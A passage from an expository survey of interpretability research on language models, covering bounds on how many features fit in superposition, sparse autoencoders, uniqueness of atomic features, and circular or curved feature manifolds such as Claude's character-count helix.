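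This stops working when features outnumber dimensions. Add a third feature, rain = (0, 1). On a text only about rain, the cat probe now returns −0.75. Better probes can reduce such errors but not remove them all. With m features in d dimensions, exact readout would require the matrix BᵀA of products bᵢ·aⱼ to be the m × m identity, which has rank m, but BᵀA has rank at most d. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a formula for the smallest achievable worst-case error. Some probe must respond to another feature at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))) times as strongly as to its own. For three features in a plane, this minimum is one half, and three vectors at 120 degrees to each other achieve it.

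### Compressed sensing

A non-linear decoder can do better with the same three vectors. The activation (0.6, 0.8) could come from happy alone, with the value 1, or from cat with 0.6 and rain with 0.8. If we choose the combination with the smallest sum of absolute values, we pick happy, because 1 is less than 1.4. The same rule correctly identifies cat and rain when either occurs alone. It fails when cat and rain are both fully active, because the activation (1, 1) can also be written as 0.25 of cat and 1.25 of happy, which add up to 1.5 rather than 2.

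This rule, known as ℓ₁-minimization, comes from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. A list is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are not zero. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho established the main results around 2006. For a suitable matrix A with

d = O(k log(m/k))

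dimensions, ℓ₁-minimization recovers every k-sparse z exactly from Az. The O means "at most a constant multiple of". According to *Emergent phases of superposition*, recovery fails sharply when the number of measurements falls below about k log(m/k).

### The bounds for linear readout

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are necessary if the decoder must be linear. Let d(m, k, ε) be the smallest dimension in which some choice of vectors and probes reads all m features to within ε, for every k-sparse z with entries between −1 and 1. They prove

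d(m, k, ε) = O(k² log m / ε²),
d(m, k, ε) = Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)).

The Ω means "at least a constant multiple of", and here the constant depends on ε. The lower bound requires ε > k^(3/2)√5/√m.

For fixed k and ε, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, whether or not the decoder is linear. Doubling k, the number of features that can be active together, roughly doubles the number of dimensions compressed sensing needs but roughly quadruples the number linear readout needs.

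The upper bound uses random vectors as the feature vectors, because random vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. Each feature is read by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's own vector. If every two feature vectors have a dot product below ε/k in absolute value, then k active features add an error of less than k × ε/k = ε to a reading.

The lower bound must hold for any choice of probes, so its proof uses the matrix BᵀA. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each probe has to detect its own feature. A theorem of Noga Alon shows that a low-rank matrix with such a diagonal cannot have only tiny entries elsewhere. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features therefore contains a pair in which one feature's probe responds to the other with strength above ε/k. Turán's theorem for graphs then implies that some probe responds this strongly to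 at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so the probe's error exceeds ε in a text where exactly those k features are fully active.

Giving the probes a bias and a ReLU does not help much. Garg and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for the easier task of deciding whether each feature is on or off. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so it cannot separate texts that no threshold separates. The one-dimensional example is consistent with this. When at most one feature is active there, the threshold h > 0.5 already detects the first feature without a ReLU, and the ReLU improves the estimated value by turning a reading of −1 into 0.

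The bounds also imply little about the angles between features. Garg and colleagues add one long vector to every feature vector and another, nearly orthogonal to everything else, to every probe. If the added vectors are three times as long as the originals, any two features have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own probe. The probes still work, although the construction may need 256 times as many dimensions. Such arrangements are impossible if all feature vectors and probes have lengths close to 1. Without this restriction, a high cosine between two features does not show that they interfere.

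### Realistic numbers

Two random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 or −1/64. If 32 other features are fully active and each adds an error of the same sign to the reading of an absent feature, the total error is 32/64 = 0.5, so the absent feature looks half present. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about √32/64 = 0.09. To keep the error small with k active features, the dimension d must grow like k² if the errors align, but only like k if their signs are random.

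Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a theorem of the second kind. Choose any set of k features and then draw all m directions at random. Without noise, the linear readings of all m features are within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

We fix the set of active features before drawing the directions, so nobody can pick the worst set for a given arrangement. On average, a random arrangement fails on at most a fraction δ of all sets.

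We take realistic values of k and m from the sparse autoencoders in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), which were trained on models with 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions. The largest autoencoder had 131,072 features, and the autoencoders allowed between 32 and 128 active features per text. The table uses m = 131,072, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. Its last column leaves out the unknown constant in the compressed sensing bound.

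| Active features k | Dimensions sufficient for linear readout of every set | Dimensions sufficient for linear readout of a given set, with 99 percent probability | k ln(m/k), for ℓ₁-minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,017 | 547 | 42 |
| 32 | 193,061 | 4,373 | 266 |
| 128 | 3.1 million | 17,492 | 887 |

With 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee for every set covers at most 4 active features, and Vompa's covers at most 29. Both formulas give sufficient conditions, so a model could handle more. The lower bound does not establish how many more, because its constant is unknown and its condition fails at this m and ε for k above 18. Garg and colleagues focus mainly on k of order log m, and the natural logarithm of 131,072 is only about 12. The theorem establishes how the required number of dimensions grows, but not whether 4,096 are enough for a model with 32 active features.

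Adding features to an already crowded space raises the minimum interference only slightly. The forum post *how much superposition is there* concludes that 16,000 features in 768 dimensions are plenty for a realistic test of sparse autoencoders, and the formula for minimum interference supports this. For m features in d dimensions, the square of the minimum is (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), which approaches 1/d as m grows and has already reached 95 percent of that limit with 16,000 features. Having more features active at once would make the test much harder.

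Some estimates of capacity count only nearly orthogonal directions. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026), for example, uses a model's input token vectors to estimate how much overlap the model tolerates, and from that how many directions its space can support. Such a count does not guarantee that a decoder can recover sums of these directions, as the failure with cat and rain shows.

### Looking for the features of a trained model

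So far we have assumed that the vectors in A are known. In a trained language model they are not, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the standard version, it computes

z = ReLU(W(h − c) + b),
ĥ = Az + c,

where the columns of A are the dictionary directions, and W, b and c are further numbers set by training. The training loss is

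‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second favours explanations with few active features. For the activation (0.6, 0.8), happy alone and the mixture of cat and rain both give a perfect reconstruction, but the penalty is λ for happy and 1.4λ for the mixture. The columns of A must have a fixed length, since otherwise shrinking z and lengthening the columns would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Peng and colleagues used another version, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

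The loss resembles ℓ₁-minimization, but the encoder has to find z in a single step. Vompa therefore argues that standard sparse autoencoders share the limits of linear readout and could miss features that a model stores more densely. Vompa's proposed remedy, IHT-SAE, repeatedly corrects z using the difference between the activation and its current reconstruction.

A good score does not show that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values got scores close to those of fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

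Borobia and colleagues compared the arrangement of real dictionaries with a random baseline. They examined 24 published sparse autoencoders and 16 sets of the fixed vectors that neurons add to a language model's running total. For each set of vectors, they calculated the average squared interference under the best linear probes and divided it by the theoretical minimum.

| Vectors | Interference relative to the minimum |
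|---|---|
| Random vectors | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized model | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| The 40 published sets | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

Random vectors are almost optimal by this measure, so a result near the minimum is no evidence that training found an efficient arrangement. All 40 published sets had more interference than equally many random vectors of the same dimension. In 10 layers, the researchers could compare autoencoders trained in the same way on a trained and an untrained model. The excess largely vanished for the untrained model, so it comes from what the trained model learned. Shared components, such as the one that animal words have in common, are a plausible source. However, the measure counts all pairs of features equally, although overlap does little harm between features that rarely occur together and may even help between those that often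 do. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose similar directions can make both easier to detect, though perhaps with worse results for a text about Christmas in July.

### Whether the features are unique

Several dictionaries might describe the same activations equally well, and then it would make little sense to speak of the model's features. Peng and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this cannot happen. They assume that every activation has the form

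f(x) = Az(x),

where x is a text, the M columns of A have length 1, and z(x) has no negative entries and at most K positive ones. They call these M features atomic. They also assume that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Two different K-sparse lists differ by such a v, so they can never produce the same activation.

Now take a rival dictionary with M′ features that also reproduces every activation exactly, uses at most K′ features per text and meets the same kind of condition. By their Theorem 1:

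1. K′ cannot be smaller than K.
2. If M′ = M and K′ = K, the rival is the original dictionary with its features in a different order.
3. If M′ is smaller than M, then K′ is at least 2K.

The three vectors cat, happy and rain illustrate the last point. If every text contains only one of these features, then K = 1. We can drop happy from the dictionary because its vector, (0.6, 0.8), is 0.6 times cat plus 0.8 times rain. But a text containing happy then needs two features instead of one. For larger K, the proof links each atomic feature to the rival features needed to express its vector. If K′ is less than 2K, a version of Hall's marriage theorem assigns each atomic feature a different rival feature, so the rival dictionary cannot be smaller. The researchers proved restricted versions, AI proved the final theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

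The theorem also assumes that for every set of K features, there are texts in which no other features are active, and that the values of z in these texts do not all fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. With K = 2, for example, every pair of features must occur in infinitely many different proportions.

No finite collection of texts satisfies this condition when K is at least 2, since each text's values lie on a single line through the origin. Hierarchies also violate it. If every text that activates mammal also activates animal, then a set that contains mammal but not animal is never the complete set of active features. Peng and colleagues point out that the directions of such features are no longer strictly unique, although the pattern of which texts activate each feature can be. Theorem 1 also does not rule out larger dictionaries that describe the same activations.

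### Tests on two embedding models

An autoencoder never reproduces activations exactly, and it may have far fewer features than the model. Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, for this case. If the autoencoder's error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and the training texts are sufficiently varied, it recovers every atomic feature that is common enough compared with all the features too rare to fit. Larger autoencoders should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, since if the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls like 1/i², the number of features it covers grows only like the square root of the dictionary's size.

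The researchers tested this on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts and counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. In the autoencoders with 4,096 features, 73 percent of the directions for Gemini and 69 percent for Nemotron had a match in every larger autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on different collections of texts shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. Principal components, the directions of greatest variance, matched in at most 15 percent of cases, and usually in far fewer.

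These results are hard to reconcile with the view that an autoencoder's features merely split into finer ones as it grows. Earlier studies had found such splitting, and had also found that autoencoders differing only in their random starting values learned different features. Peng and colleagues attribute the splitting to small dictionaries and overly strict limits on k. In the Gemini model, a feature for words beginning with "a" became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then returned in the largest dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller autoencoders the same k as the largest, the feature no longer became harder to find.

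The two largest autoencoders also shared about 11,000 features (8 percent) across the two models, where two features match if their values on the same texts have a correlation of at least 0.7. This comparison does not depend on either model's coordinates. The theory predicts stable features, but finding them does not prove that every activation is a sparse sum of atomic features, since a partly correct description could also produce them. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the running total inside a language model, where most work on probes and steering is done. They suggest that features that run along curves may also be combinations of atomic ones.

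### Storing features and computing with them

A network must also compute with its features, which limits their number more severely than storage does. Suppose we want to be able to set a network's weights so that it computes any list of m′ new features, in any order, where each new feature is active when two given features are both active. Specifying the order alone takes about m′ log m′ bits, but a network with a few layers of d × d weights, each stored with a fixed number of bits, holds only a constant multiple of d² bits. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit that the number of new features is at most of order d²/log d. By contrast, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with d. The limit applies to networks that must be able to compute every such list, and a single list may need far fewer bits. Garg and colleagues add that a next layer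 with d₂ neurons contains only d₂ probes, so it cannot read out an exponential number of features one by one.

None of the bounds shows how many features a trained model stores. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates how many dimensions a layer would need to avoid interference, using the entropy of a sparse autoencoder's activations, but the estimate is only as good as the autoencoder. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) offers a more direct test by using the geometry of features to predict which combinations of concepts a language model will handle badly. In its analysis, small flaws in a linear decoder do the most damage when the active features have highly correlated vectors.

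Counting the features that linear probes can read would not settle how many features fit into one activation space either. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that suitable random single-layer networks make every pairwise combination of their input features linearly readable. A probe for "cat and happy" could therefore succeed on an untrained network.

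## Features that form curves and surfaces

In the bounds on capacity, each feature has one direction and one number, but some features need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 small, an open model OpenAI released in 2019, arranges the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. Months of the year and years of the twentieth century also lie around circles in GPT-2, as do days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

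The researchers looked for these shapes by grouping the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity. For each of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, they rebuilt activations from that cluster's directions alone and examined the resulting points. They expected an autoencoder to represent a circle with many similar directions, each covering a short arc. Two perpendicular directions could also describe the circle, but both would be active almost everywhere on it, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The circles mostly appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

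### Telling one feature from several

A plot can show two unrelated features together, such as latitude and longitude, so two coordinates do not make a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it in one of two ways:

1. The two parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
2. The feature is a mixture of parts that never occur together, at least one of which takes up fewer dimensions. An example is a feature for breeds of dog in which each breed has its own direction.

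A feature that allows neither split is irreducible. If "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are equally frequent, their whitened square is reducible, because its two coordinates, gender and language, are independent. More than four points on a circle, such as the seven days or twelve months, cannot be split into independent coordinates. Independent coordinates place the points on a full grid of rows and columns, and a straight line meets a circle at most twice, so the grid can have at most two rows and two columns. Four evenly spaced and equally frequent seasons, however, would count as two independent features, even if the model treated them as a cycle. The definition is purely statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, and does not refer to what the model computes.

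Real data never meet the second condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure the largest share of points that lie close to a single line (or, in more dimensions, a hyperplane). If seven breeds of dog have seven perpendicular directions, six of the breeds have the value zero in the direction of the seventh, so the share is 6/7, or 86 percent. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, a line passes through at most two of them, so the share is 2/7, or 29 percent. A second index measures how much dependence remains between the coordinates after the rotation that minimizes it. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000 on a score that combines both indices. The researchers could interpret few of the other high-scoring clusters and do not know why.

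### What remains linear

A circle lies in a flat plane, and an activation can still be a sum of features. Engels and colleagues write it as

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …,

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers and each Vᵢ is a matrix whose columns span that feature's subspace. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another. If every matrix has a single column, this is the older formula with one direction per feature.

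Two linear probes can therefore read a day's position on the circle, (cos θ, sin θ). A single probe cannot recover the order of the days, because its output rises along one half of the circle and falls along the other. No fixed steering vector moves every day to the next, because the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Tuesday to Wednesday differ in direction by 360/7, or about 51 degrees. A rotation of the plane by that angle moves every day forward by one, and a rotation is a linear map. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in the sense of lying in a low-dimensional subspace, and reject only the claim that the subspace always has one dimension.

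### Distances along a curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a theory that covers circles and other shapes. It defines a feature as a metric space (Z, d), whose points are the feature's possible values. Z is an interval for years, a circle for hues, and a single point for a feature that can only be present or absent. If a text has the feature with value z, its activation contains a unit vector φ(z), scaled by how strongly the feature is present.

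Their first hypothesis, called continuous correspondence, is that φ is continuous and sends different values to different vectors. They also assume that Z is compact, which for an interval means that it has finite length and includes its endpoints. By a standard theorem, the inverse of φ is then continuous too, so the vectors have the same topology as the feature. An interval becomes a curve that never crosses itself, and a circle becomes a closed loop. Such a curve, loop or surface is a feature manifold. (Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, uses "manifold" for the set of all activations at a layer, which is a different object.)

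The second hypothesis connects distance with cosine similarity. For values closer together than some ε,

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²),

where g has continuous second derivatives and g′(0) < 0, so similarity falls as distance grows. To see what follows for lengths, start with two unit vectors u and v:

‖u − v‖² = u·u + v·v − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos(u, v).

At distance zero the cosine is 1, so g(0) = 1, and for small d the value of g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d². Hence

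‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² ≈ 2 − 2(1 + g′(0)d²) = −2g′(0)d².

A short step of length d in the feature becomes a step of about √(−2g′(0)) × d in activation space. The length of a path is the limit of sums over ever shorter steps. The error in each step is at most of order d², so the total error vanishes as the steps shrink. This gives Theorem 1:

length along the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in Z.

We can check the constant on a circle of dates. Two dates d days apart have cosine cos(2πd/365), which is about 1 − ½(2π/365)²d² for small d. So g′(0) = −½(2π/365)², and the constant is 2π/365, or about 0.0172. Multiplying it by 365 days gives 2π, the circumference of a unit circle.

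The theorem also holds for loops that wind through more dimensions. Suppose each angle θ maps to (cos θ, sin θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)/√2. The cosine between two points an angle δ apart is (cos δ + cos 3δ)/2, or about 1 − 2.5δ² for small δ. The constant is √5, so this loop is 2.24 times as long as the plain circle. The cosines below are for twelve months spaced evenly along each loop.

| Months apart | Cosine on the circle | Cosine on the winding loop |
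|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −0.87 | −0.43 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 |

On the winding loop, January is more similar to May than to March. Distance along the loop still measures how far apart two distant months are, but the cosine between them is a poor measure of it. The second hypothesis therefore concerns only nearby values.

### Colours, dates and years

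Modell and colleagues tested the theory on features for colours, dates and years. They represented the colours and dates with an OpenAI embedding model that turns a text into a unit vector with 3,072 coordinates. For the years, they used the cluster that Engels and colleagues had found in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Plotted in three dimensions, the colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, the dates formed a loop in calendar order, and the years formed a bent curve.

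To measure position along the curve of years, they linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and computed the length of the shortest path through these links from 1900 to each other year. The resulting order had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.97 with the true order, so about 98.5 percent of pairs of years were in the right order. The Spearman rank correlation was over 0.99. This supports the first hypothesis, which concerns only topology.

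The second hypothesis requires distances along the manifold to be proportional to distances in the feature. They were nearly proportional for dates, with a Pearson correlation of 0.97, and the evidence was weaker for colours. For calendar years, the test failed when distance was the number of years between them, because the curve places recent years further apart. Modell and colleagues replaced each year by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are nearly six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901.

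The second result for years is weaker evidence than it appears from the figure, because the researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the plain one had failed on the same data. Any smooth curve has the geometry of an interval if we measure the feature by distance along the curve. So the theory can fail for a one-dimensional feature only if we fix the scale beforehand.

The embeddings also fitted the simple metric spaces only after projection onto a few principal components, and the discarded components often had clear structure. One false link between distant parts of a curve can shorten many nearest-neighbour routes at once. Route lengths, like angles, also depend on the choice of inner product.

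### Why a line might bend

Modell and colleagues suggest that representing a year, which is a single number, in more dimensions than a straight line or simple arc needs lets the next layer read more functions of the year with linear operations. Let z run from −1 for the earliest year to 1 for the latest. On a straight line, every linear probe has the form wz + b, which rises, falls or stays constant, so no probe can be positive only in the middle of the century. If the network stores (z, z²), the probe 0.25 − z² is positive exactly when z lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Their construction uses p + 2 dimensions to make all polynomials up to degree p readable while keeping every vector at length one.

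Bending also separates neighbouring values. In the table, adjacent months have a cosine of 0.87 on the circle and 0.43 on the winding loop. The distance between them roughly doubles, from 0.52 to 1.07, although all the vectors still have length one.

### How Claude counts characters

Much of the text that language models train on has lines of limited width, such as old emails and source code. To predict a line break, a model needs the number of characters already in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. Its input is only a sequence of tokens, which doesn't include these numbers. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They replaced the line breaks in a collection of prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually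 predicted the breaks correctly at every width.

A linear probe on activations after layer 1 predicted the number of characters in the line so far with an R² of 0.985. The probe could fit this well whether the activations followed a straight line or a curve with one steadily rising coordinate. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance among the averages. In these six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve, something like a helix. Ten features from a sparse dictionary cover the curve. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges get wider as the count grows.

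Two interventions showed that the model uses this subspace. Removing it made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also took a sentence whose last line had 42 characters and, within the six dimensions only, replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line.

The cosine between the vectors for two counts first falls as the counts get further apart, then rises, then falls again, as on the winding loop. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and explain it as a compromise. Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to those of nearby counts and perpendicular to all others, but that takes about as many dimensions as there are counts. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the strongest components of the ideal pattern, and dropping the others causes the ringing.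 Placing the counts along a ray would be worse, because keeping 150 points distinguishable would require some vectors to be far longer than others.

At each line break, the model uses a second curve to represent the width of the line that just ended. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions, compares the two curves by taking the dot product of a query and a key. Its weights twist one curve so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly larger than i.

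A circle shows why this takes at least two dimensions. If the count i and the width k are unit vectors at angles of 2i and 2k degrees, and the count is rotated by a further 10 degrees, their dot product is cos(2(k − i)° − 10°). This peaks when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. If both were single numbers, the dot product would be a multiple of ik, which has no peak at any particular difference.

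One such head is not enough, because the output of one was almost the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a curve along which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Two dimensions capture 92 percent of the curve's variance.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can therefore separate the cases in which the word fits from those in which it is too long. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to average activations in three dimensions and applied it to real text. Given one position before a line break and one before an ordinary word, it ranked them correctly 91 percent of the time.

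**The origin of the curve.** Several attention heads in the first layer together produce the character count. Each roughly estimates the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at an average of about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the lines point in different directions and the sum of the outputs is curved. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

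The account also predicted a failure. Some of the counting heads respond to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that record changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, the heads attended to it as well as to the last line break, and the model no longer predicted the break reliably. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and those with a large effect mostly came from code.

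This is unusually complete evidence for a single behaviour, but it took much expert labour, and the quantity studied can be computed from the text. The researchers made little progress in their first attempt, which used one-dimensional probes and no dictionary features. They also left open how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It is unclear how far the details apply to other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), which repeats part of the study on open models such as Llama 3.1-8B, partly disagrees with the original.

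### Whether sparse autoencoders capture manifolds

Engels et al. and Gurnee et al. both used sparse dictionaries to find their curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel et al. (2026) ask how well sparse autoencoders, the standard tool, suit this task. They distinguish two ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. In capture, a small group of directions spans the subspace that contains the curve, and the same group is active at every point. In tiling, different directions cover different stretches of the curve.

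They prove that capture is possible for an idealized decoder if its reconstruction error is small and the dictionary contains k directions that span the curve's k-dimensional subspace. The theorem also requires the absolute cosine between any two dictionary directions to be below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 1/3 for a circle in a plane and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions, like the one for character counts. A trained autoencoder is more limited because its coefficients cannot be negative. Two directions can therefore reach only the arc between them, and a full circle around the origin takes at least three.

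The researchers first tested this on artificial data, made by adding up points from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and Möbius strips. The autoencoder captured the shapes best when it could use about four features per input. It broke them into unrelated pieces when it could use fewer, and spread them over many redundant features when it could use more.

They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how many features it took to reconstruct known manifolds, such as those for days, colours and temperatures. The reconstructions kept improving as features were added, well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. For the manifold of years, most autoencoders learned some features for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. The geometry can be recovered from the features together, but not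 from any single feature.

To find new manifolds, Engels and colleagues grouped directions by cosine similarity, but directions that cover distant parts of a curve need not be similar, and those that span its subspace may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they are active. They fit an Ising model to estimate how strongly each pair of features tends to be active together or apart, after accounting for the other features and each feature's overall frequency. In a small test on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature, this method recovered the groups and cosine similarity did not. Applied without labels, it found known manifolds and a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text, though Bhalla and colleagues regard such grouping as a workaround.

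They also suggest that tiling explains why autoencoders trained from different starting values learn different features, since there are many ways to cut a curve into pieces. The line-break study offers a partial counterexample, in which dictionaries of different sizes cut the curve of character counts in roughly the same places, perhaps because the start of the line provides a fixed point.

### Fitting a manifold to labelled data

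If a researcher already has a concept in mind, labels can replace the dictionary. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, assumes that an activation is h = φ(z) + η, where z is the known value of the concept and η contains everything else. An ordinary linear probe would predict z. Modell's Manifold Probe also learns which functions of z a linear probe can predict best. It minimizes the average of

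(f(z) − w·h − b)²

over the function f, the vector w and the number b, with f scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. It then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Statisticians will recognize a relative of canonical correlation analysis. Finally, regressing the activations on each function fₖ gives a vector uₖ, and the estimated manifold is f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + ….

Modell applied the probe to activations of Llama 2-7B for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and for 17,381 places in the United States. For release dates, the most predictable function was almost the date itself, which agrees with earlier work that found a linear representation of time. The probe also found functions that an ordinary regression would miss. After a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, five of them only roughly separate the decades, with R² between 0.34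 and 0.44 on held-out works at layer 16. The places form a surface, and many of its functions pick out individual states.

The derivation assumes that z and η are independent, which is doubtful for songs because genres and languages change over the decades. If they are dependent, the probe estimates φ(z) plus the average of everything else for works of that year. The method may also need tens of thousands of examples in a large model.

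In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compare a list of candidate shapes to find which fits best. Each candidate is a rule for the distance between two labels. For dates on a circle, the rule is 2 sin(πδ), the chord length on a unit circle, where δ is the shorter way round between the two dates as a fraction of a year. The method finds the linear projection to three dimensions in which distances match the rule as closely as possible, then scores it on held-out examples by the normalized squared error, called stress.

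The researchers gave models with 2 to 70 billion parameters short questions about time, then compared how well lines, semicircles, circles, clusters and logarithmic versions of some of these shapes fitted the models' representations. A circle usually fitted dates best, and a logarithmic line usually fitted durations best, although the durations in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically, which could explain the logarithmic fit. The shape also depended on the question. When the same sentences about birthdays ended by asking who was born in a particular season, the dates formed clusters in the representations at the end of the prompt. For cities, a sphere fitted better than a plane.

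The fit was much worse when the labels were shuffled as a control. For the duration task in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the score (minus the logarithm of the stress) was 2.17 with the true labels and 0.47 with shuffled ones. The method therefore does not produce a good fit regardless of the data. But the scores of different candidate shapes were often so close that the researchers needed 500 rounds of resampling to rank them, and the best-scoring candidate may still be wrong. They consider it possible that models represent the same feature with several shapes at once.

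### Steering along a curve

If a feature lies on a curve, a straight path between two of its values leaves the curve. On a circle of months, the midpoint between April and June is in the direction of May but at only 87 percent of the radius. The midpoint between January and July is the centre, which is equally far from every month.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B sequences of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one closely matched that distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of 100, the activations traced a smooth curve. Linear probes distinguished nine means with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. However, a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means did not work further along the curve.

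The researchers then steered activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. Moving them along a straight path through activation space brought the predicted mean to 500, but the spread of the predictions grew well beyond 100. When they moved the activations along a smooth curve fitted to the average activation for each mean, the spread stayed close to 100.

Softmax alone does not explain the difference. Halfway between two context embeddings, each token's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends. For normal distributions with means 300 and 700, this involves the average of two squares,

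½(x − 300)² + ½(x − 700)² = (x − 500)² + 40,000,

and the constant cancels. The result is exactly a normal distribution with mean 500 and the original standard deviation. A straight path between context embeddings would therefore have done no harm if the model's predictions had been exactly normal. The extra spread must come from some departure from this ideal case, such as tails that are too heavy or the normalization step between the last layer's output and the unembedding vectors. So the curve tells us about this network's activations, and the task itself does not require one.

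In an experiment with release dates, Modell used points on the estimated manifold as steering vectors. For 1,400 works, Modell added the vector for each target year to the activation at the end of the title, one layer at a time, and recorded the probability that the model gave to answers within two years of the target. Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's true decade, and had no effect from layer 20 onward. It hardly affected the model's ability to answer with a year, except for targets in the 1950s. Modell compared the steered runs with unsteered ones, so the experiment does not show whether following the curve works better than following a straight line.

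For small steps, the choice of path may not matter much. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in a straight line from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the output probabilities changed smoothly. Surfaces are harder to handle than curves. Sarfati and colleagues could not reconstruct the sheet of activations for all means and standard deviations by adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the standard deviation. The Manifold Probe, however, assumes that separate concepts add up in this way.

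### When a curve shows that the model uses it

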